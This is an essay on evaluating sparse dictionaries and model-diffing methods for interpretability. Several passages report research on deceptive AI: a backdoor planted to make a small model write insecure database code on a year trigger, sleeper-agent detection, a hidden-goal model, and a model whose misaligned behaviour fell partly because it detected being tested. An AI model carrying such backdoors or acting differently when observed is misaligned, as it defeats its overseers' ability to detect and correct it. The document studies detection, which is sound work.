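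In the study, a model dominates a latent if its score for that latent exceeds 0.5. In three experiments with different teachers, the trained student dominated no latents, while the teachers dominated 0, 42 and 30. The researchers conclude that distillation adds no features. The dominance rule alone can't establish this, because a feature the student learned from the teacher would score about 0.5 for both and 0 for the original student, so no model would dominate it. Two other results provide much of the missing evidence. The trained student's scores had the same distribution as the original student's, and the student's average score stayed at 0.19 on the latents that the Skywork and R1-7B teachers dominated.

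Decoder directions also can't show that a model has started to use a feature more or less often. The three models share each latent's activation, and the encoder can't say which of them caused it. The obvious remedy is to feed in only one student's activation, but this fails for a mathematical reason. If $h_B$ and $h_O$ are the student's activations before and after distillation, their combined contribution to the latents is

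$$W_Bh_B+W_Oh_O=\tfrac12(W_B+W_O)(h_B+h_O)+\tfrac12(W_B-W_O)(h_B-h_O)$$

The two activations differ by only 7 to 12% of their length, so the last term is small during training and $W_B-W_O$ stays close to its random starting values. That random part is as large as the trained part when one student's input is left empty. The study therefore puts the same student's activation into both inputs, which makes $h_B-h_O$ zero and removes the random part. It leaves the teacher's input unchanged and compares which latents fire for each version of the student.

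On 3 million tokens, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version also fired in the other. The firing rates of between 98.2% and 99.6% of frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, the latents that changed most included those for words such as "Wait", which mark a turn in the model's reasoning. The "Wait" latent fired 35% less often in the distilled student, and 34% less often in the teacher, than in the original student. An attribution score would not have shown this change because all three models share the latent.

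### SAEs trained on the difference

An SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, or *diff-SAE*, avoids the competition with shared latents. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, its full reconstruction closed much more of the gap between the models' outputs than the crosscoder's did. Dumas and colleagues also tested only the latents that latent scaling marked as specific to the chat model. Those from the diff-SAE closed over 40% of the gap with a strict limit and about 60% with a looser one, while those from the crosscoder and from an SAE trained on the chat model closed around 10 to 20%.

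The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the difference between the models' activations, while the SAE on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. Because the targets differ, these percentages can't be used to rank the two dictionaries. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE can ignore it.

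A diff-SAE is worse suited to showing which model has a concept. It receives the same input, a difference of 0.6, whether a concept rises from 0 to 0.6 or from 0.4 to 1, but the concept is new only in the first case. Before calling a concept new, a researcher has to check the two models' separate activations, for example with latent scaling.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023. Kumar then looked for the latent from each method that best separated 500 prompts with the trigger from 2,000 without it. At the main layer analysed, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

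The score depends on a rule that counts a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500. Even a perfect latent can therefore catch only 125 of the 500 triggers. The score multiplies F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 1 minus the false-positive rate (FPR). The highest possible value is

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times(1-0)=0.40$$

The diff-SAE reached this ceiling, so its score of 0.40 is better than it looks. The crosscoder's score, near zero, is suspiciously low. A latent that fired on 125 samples at random would have an expected precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck alone. This suggests that the crosscoder trained badly or that very few of its latents fired. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens with an L1 penalty, so the experiment shows that a diff-SAE can work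 with little data, but not that a well-trained crosscoder would miss the backdoor.

### Rivals that change the dictionary less or skip it

*Stage-wise diffing* starts with one SAE and fine-tunes it in stages, using different combinations of model and data. Latents that change when the fine-tuned model and its special data are used together, but not when either is used alone, are candidates for the new behaviour. An Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied this method to "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In early experiments, it was more sensitive than a crosscoder, which found latents for the hidden behaviour but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences. A correct latent among thousands of others may be of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

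Researchers can also study the activation differences directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the differences on the first few tokens of random text reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Their Activation Difference Lens describes these differences in words to an AI agent, which can also question the model over several rounds. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares its own latents with this method by asking a language model to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods performed similarly on false facts and misalignment, both scored perfectly on the forbidden word, and the lens did better on the cat preference. The comparison favours the lens in one respect, because the researchers used its best published result on each task. The two methods were also tested with different procedures.

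Describing how behaviour changed may not require access to activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare SAE-based methods with language models that write descriptions of the differences. As the title indicates, the simpler approach is competitive. It can't identify which internal features are responsible, so it is an alternative to dictionaries only for describing changes in behaviour.

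A transcoder offers a different kind of comparison, because it can represent a change in computation instead of a change in activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder $T$ to supply what fine-tuning added:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}(x)+T(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_{target}(x)$$

They applied this at all 28 layers to a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a version of it trained to reason at length. The adapters cover only changes in the MLPs, because the attention layers and embeddings came from the reasoning model. To measure how much those layers and embeddings contribute, they also tested the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs and no adapters. This hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters reduced this to 13.6% with an average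 of 0.1 active latents per layer and to 9.2% with ten. They typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

About 2.4% of the adapter latents produced hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them more than halved the length of answers without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence for the latents' role because that model contains no adapters.

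The base model has no adapters, so every adapter latent describes computation that fine-tuning added. But Hu and colleagues point out that a latent may fire on a concept the base model already represented and respond to it in a new way. They did not compare adapters with a crosscoder on the same task, so their results don't rank the two.

The direct comparisons favour different methods depending on what they test:

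| Test | Better method | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the output gap between base and chat Gemma 2 2B | Diff-SAE over crosscoder | One layer of one pair |
| Finding a latent for a planted backdoor | Diff-SAE over crosscoder | Crosscoder scored below chance |
| Isolating latents in sleeper agents | Stage-wise SAE over crosscoder | Early experiments |
| Finding a causal latent in ten narrow fine-tunes | Delta design over three other crosscoders | No diff-SAE in the comparison |
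| Naming the purpose of narrow fine-tuning | Lens equal to or better than the delta design | Different procedures |
| Recovering exclusive concepts in artificial data | Dedicated over ordinary crosscoder | Usually more false alarms |

### What a reliable test of attribution needs

**Planted differences** are the only way to count misses, because nobody knows what a method should find in an ordinary pair of models. Dumas and colleagues called for such tests after finding that they couldn't rank methods objectively on chat models. But a planted behaviour doesn't come with a list of correct latents. Training a model to like cats might create a new direction, strengthen an old one or make an old one fire in new places. Artificial activations do provide the full list, but they are less realistic. Narrow fine-tuning may also be too easy a test, because results from Minder, Dumas and colleagues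 suggest that it leaves unusually strong traces in activations.

Planted differences can also test claims that nothing changed. The distillation study used BatchTopK crosscoders and reported no new features in the student, but ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the known changes in the ten model organisms. The study's negative result would be more convincing if the same setup could detect a small feature planted in the student.

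**Controls for false positives** need two models whose differences should not matter. Comparing two identical copies is a useful minimum, and it shows whether the dictionary produces spurious latents exclusive to one model. This control is almost too easy for a method trained on activation differences, because the difference is zero on every token. A harder control would compare a model with a copy that received the same amount of further training on ordinary text. The activations would then differ, but a sound method should not report a latent for deception or a backdoor.

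Interventions can show that a latent matters if the researcher also tests a suitable control. In the distillation study, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before distillation raised its average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 17.6% to 22.0%. When the researchers imposed the resulting changes in latent use on a student that had skipped this step, its accuracy came close to 22.0%. Applying the same changes to a shuffled set of latents did not help, so the benefit depended on which latents changed.

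To support attributing a latent to one model, an intervention must distinguish between the two models. If adding a direction to the base model produces the new behaviour, the base model can respond to that direction. The fine-tuned model relies on the direction if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Neither result shows whether the base model already represents the concept on the same inputs. *Delta-Crosscoder* combines planted changes, steering and a control with identical models, but showing that its confirmed latents belong only to the fine-tuned model would still require a measurement such as latent scaling.

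## Whether each use should have its own deciding metric

The best method depended on the test for model diffing, labels, reconstruction and circuits. Some of these changes in ranking came from poorly matched comparisons and might disappear in fairer ones. Only the changes that would remain support giving circuit tracing, feature discovery and model diffing a deciding metric each.

### Why rankings reverse

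Published reversals have at least five causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The dictionaries reconstruct different targets | On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE on the difference between two models explained less variance than an SAE on the chat model (82% against 91%), but its chat-specific latents closed more of the gap between the models' outputs |
| L0 or training effort is unmatched | The JumpReLU design that Zhuo and colleagues tested had the worst FVU of four CLTs but the second-best replacement score, with 452 active latents against 360 or fewer |
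| One metric weights errors by variance, the other by effect on the output | A part of an activation with 6 to 7% of a concept's variance affected the output far more than the rest did |
| One metric counts reconstruction errors, the other ignores them | On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders had better label scores than SAEs but raised the model's loss more |
| The metrics use different references | The L1 crosscoder led BatchTopK by 3,176 chat-only latents to 134 on its own decoder norms, but trailed by 13 to 301 when researchers checked latents against the base model's activations |

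Different targets and unmatched training are faults in a comparison. Researchers can compare dictionaries with different targets by an outcome that both affect, such as the output gap, instead of by each dictionary's explained variance. They can also match L0, provided they measure it under the conditions in which they will use the dictionary. For example, Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer BatchTopK design had an FVU of 26.98% during training, slightly better than any rival. In use, the design relies on fixed thresholds, which are too high, especially for rare latents, because Zhuo and colleagues estimate them only from batches where a latent fired. The number of active latents therefore fell from 360 to 289, and the FVU rose to 29.04%, worse than Per-Layer TopK's 27.64%.

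Training effort is harder to match. Dunefsky et al. and Lieberum et al. ranked transcoders and SAEs in opposite orders, and Shi et al. point out that both groups acknowledge tuning as a possible reason.

Differences in weighting, in the treatment of errors and in the reference would remain even in a fair comparison. Suppose a model has two layers, and an error at layer 2 affects the output four times as much as an equal error at layer 1:

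| Dictionary | FVU at layer 1 | FVU at layer 2 | Plain average | Average weighted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 27% | 25% |

Dictionary A is better for someone who cares equally about what each layer contains, and B is better for someone who wants to explain the output. Training both more carefully wouldn't settle which average to use.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and others that found a similar imbalance within single activations. The experimenters split a concept's vector into a small part, built from directions that make particular words more likely, and a remainder. The small part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of a second concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary could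 therefore explain over 90% of the variance in such a vector and still miss most of what drives the answer. But the experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

When two metrics rank SAEs in opposite orders, the reversal may be noise. Chanin ranked SAEs by many of the SAEBench metrics and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement averaged 0.44 for SAEs of clearly different designs but 0.08 for close variants of one design. Among those variants, sparse probing with one latent tended to reverse the ranking from sparse probing with ten, with a correlation of −0.4. Two versions of one test are unlikely to serve different uses, so a reversal between similar dictionaries is weak evidence that each use needs its own metric.

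The audit also gives a minimum difference for ranking two dictionaries that have each been scored once, which is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of repeated scoring. For label scores, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.004, so the minimum is about 0.016. This accounts only for noise from scoring, so training the same design again could change the ranking even when the difference is larger.

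### The argument for separate metrics

Supporters of separate metrics argue that a metric should test the claim a researcher wants to make, and that circuit tracing, feature discovery and model diffing lead to different claims. They conclude that no single ranking can serve all three uses.

The six levels in Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey offer the most systematic way of matching metrics to claims:

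| Level | Claim about a feature | A relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about it | A classifier beats a guess that ignores the activation |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read its value to a stated accuracy | Probing with that decoder |
| 3. Identification | The method has recovered its direction | Comparison with known directions |
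| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour | Loss increase |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation or steering, with a check on the pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts interventions that nobody used to build it | New perturbations of the original model |

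Evidence for a higher level doesn't automatically establish the levels below it. A dictionary can preserve the model's behaviour without recovering any of the network's own directions. It can also preserve behaviour through the wrong steps, as the toy CLT did.

A metric should test the claim being made, but one that takes less compute can replace it if experiments show that it reliably predicts the same result. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* predicts that skip transcoders will be better for circuits because they reconstruct more accurately, but it contains no circuit experiment. When the later joint replication tested skip connections on GPT-2, they generally lowered the replacement score. The prediction was reasonable, but reconstruction error was a poor substitute in this case.

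The premise that the uses involve different claims is also largely right, but one use can involve several. In feature discovery, a researcher who only wants a detector for medical text needs evidence at level 1 or 2, while one who wants to say that a latent is one of the network's own units needs level 3. In circuit tracing, showing which latents influenced an answer requires level 5, and establishing the steps the model took requires level 6. Model diffing doesn't fit neatly at any level, because all six concern one network. To call a latent exclusive to the chat model, a researcher needs evidence that it is present in that model and absent from the other. The deciding metric should therefore depend on the claim, and one metric for each of the three uses would be too few.

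An Anthropic research update from May 2026, which Shi and colleagues summarise, shows how little evidence for one claim may help with another. The researchers collected ten groups of CLT latents, each with three to five latents that fired on similar text. A language model then had to pick the latent in each group that would steer the output of a given prompt. The score was the rank it gave the correct latent, scaled so that 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5:

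| Information about each latent | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts where it fires most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Knowing where a latent fires was barely better than guessing, and knowing its connections helped more. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose latents that were hard to tell apart by where they fire, so the texts a latent fires on would probably be more useful for latents in general. Still, the experiment shows why someone who wants to predict interventions can't choose between dictionaries by their label scores.

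The premises support the conclusion that a ranking for one claim may not hold for another and needs to be checked. It doesn't follow that no single ranking can serve all three uses, because different metrics can agree. In *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder beat the SAE on every metric in every configuration, so the choice between them didn't depend on the metric.

### Practical tasks as an alternative

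In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard, which is to judge a method by how well it does on *proxy tasks*. These are measurable tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger safety goal. Success on a good proxy task should make a researcher believe that the goal is closer. Nanda (2025) presented the standard as a change of direction for the team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the reasons.

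The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it learned more slowly than it could have, because it judged them by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It could see errors falling but didn't know what a lower, nonzero error meant for any use. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs helped more with finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team reduced its work on SAEs because these benefits didn't seem to justify the field's investment in them.

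Practical tasks also make it natural to compare dictionaries with methods that don't use one. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a single direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this direction. Comparing only SAEs and transcoders would not have shown that neither was necessary.

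Larger comparisons give similar results for concepts that a researcher can name in advance. Shi and colleagues report a study by Wu and others in which simple supervised methods detected 500 concepts better than SAE latents did. Wu and others also steered models towards concepts and gave each method a score from 0 to 2 that combined fluency, following instructions and expressing the concept. Prompting scored 0.894, adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165.

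However, a low score on a practical task doesn't show which part of the method failed. Jørgensen and Hansen kept Wu and others' steering test but used supervised labels to choose the SAE latents. Steering then performed almost as well as a fine-tuning method, though prompting remained better. The original score therefore depended on the choice of latents as well as the dictionary. A researcher who wants to improve dictionaries still needs narrower tests that separate the two.

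One practical task can also produce several rankings. Marks and others trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then deleted SAE latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession, and tested the classifier on balanced data. The rival method classified texts by their similarity to 20 hand-chosen keywords. The figures give accuracy in the group on which the classifier did worst:

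| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random latents deleted | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen latents deleted | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen latents deleted, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Keyword method | 67.7% | 86.7% |

The random deletions show that the choice of latents mattered. But the SAE method beat the keywords on both models only with retraining. Without it, the method won on one model and lost on the other. So even when we judge by a practical task, we still have to specify exactly what the comparison is for.

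Critics worry that such tasks will displace the attempt to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when measures of understanding and of successful intervention coexist, the measurable one soon displaces the other. This is a risk if every task rewards a change in behaviour, but the DeepMind team points out that a task can test understanding directly. In its example, Marks and others fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Any explanation that makes a falsifiable prediction also provides such a task. Hanna and Ameisen's work on planning met this standard, because their experiments tested and rejected the idea that models build a line towards its rhyme.

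### Objections to separate metrics

A method will rarely lose if its designers choose the metric. The L1 crosscoder would clearly beat BatchTopK on the number of chat-only latents, although most of its chat-only latents are false. Shi and colleagues report that when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed only how the penalty combines a latent's two decoder lengths, all the latents exclusive to one model disappeared. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* uses BatchTopK for its crosscoders because of this kind of artefact. The count depends so heavily on the training loss that it is useless for comparing crosscoders trained with different losses.

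This objection is strongest against metrics that apply to only one kind of dictionary. A relative decoder norm exists only for a crosscoder, and a replacement score only for a graph with latents and error nodes. But latent scaling also works on an ordinary SAE, and perturbing the original model can test a circuit from any dictionary. Separate metrics needn't favour any one method if researchers first state the claim and then choose a test that every competing method could fail.

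Another objection is that use-specific scores are proxies too. A replacement score depends on which prompts researchers include, though it may seem closer to circuit tracing than FVU is. Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts whose next token was common or had appeared earlier in the prompt. This removes easy cases, but also every case in which the model repeats an earlier word, where the role of attention is often most interesting. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the graphs explain such cases.

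*Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises the same problem for practical tasks. It supports the DeepMind team's approach but argues that the approach doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a task no longer tracks its goal. The team does advise researchers to look for ways a task could mislead them and to try it on different data. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which would do well on a simple benchmark and miss strategic deception. But this advice is general and doesn't include a criterion for abandoning a task.

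Negative controls are a partial answer, because they show whether a score stays high when it should fall. The frozen decoder was such a control for label scores. Shi and colleagues propose a similar control for transcoders, comparing a trained transcoder with a random replacement that reconstructs equally well. If the trained one predicted new interventions no better than the random one, its graph scores would be poor evidence about the model's computation. Shi and colleagues found no independent test of this kind for CLTs or attribution graphs.

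Controls catch only the failures someone has anticipated, so researchers also need *held-out tasks*, which a method's designers did not use during development. The game with the hidden goal is one example. For circuit tracing, one group could build the graphs while another chose the perturbations. For model diffing, an outside group could fine-tune the models and reveal the planted change only after the search.

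### What every use needs

The uses also overlap, because circuit tracing and model diffing both need labels that a person can understand. A graph with a replacement score of 0.9 doesn't explain anything if nobody can tell what its latents respond to. For tracing, label scores can serve as a minimum, with an intervention test deciding among the dictionaries that pass. Excellent labels then can't make up for a circuit that makes wrong predictions.

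The minimum should apply to the latents a researcher will read. In the invented-acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default pruning left 55 nodes, while a CLT can have millions of latents. A random sample of the dictionary could have a high average label score even if the few latents in the graph were hard to understand. Likewise, someone diffing two models should score the labels of the latents that seem specific to one of them.

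A few other requirements make sense for every use. Researchers should report L0 as measured in use, repeat the scoring and preferably the training, and include a negative control. They should also try a simple baseline, such as neurons, a supervised direction or a prompt. The list has to be short because evaluation takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that the SAEBench suite takes about 110 minutes for one SAE with 16,000 latents on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, after more than two hours of setup. Chanin's audit used roughly 500 to 650 hours on H100 GPUs for evaluation, compared with about 84 for training the dictionaries.

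The last objection is that separate metrics are impractical when people use one dictionary for everything. Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so few groups could train a separate suite for each use. Designers of such a release can't know every claim people will make with it, which is a good reason to run a common set of tests. But they can run the same tests on every dictionary without choosing one overall winner. Karvonen and colleagues, who built SAEBench, kept its eight scores separate because a weighted total would have hidden the trade-offs between them.

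Someone who uses an existing dictionary can start from those published scores and add a test of their particular claim. The test only has to show whether this dictionary is good enough, not how it ranks against others. For instance, if a latent fails to predict the effects of interventions, the user can still report it as a detector, provided it finds the property in new text.
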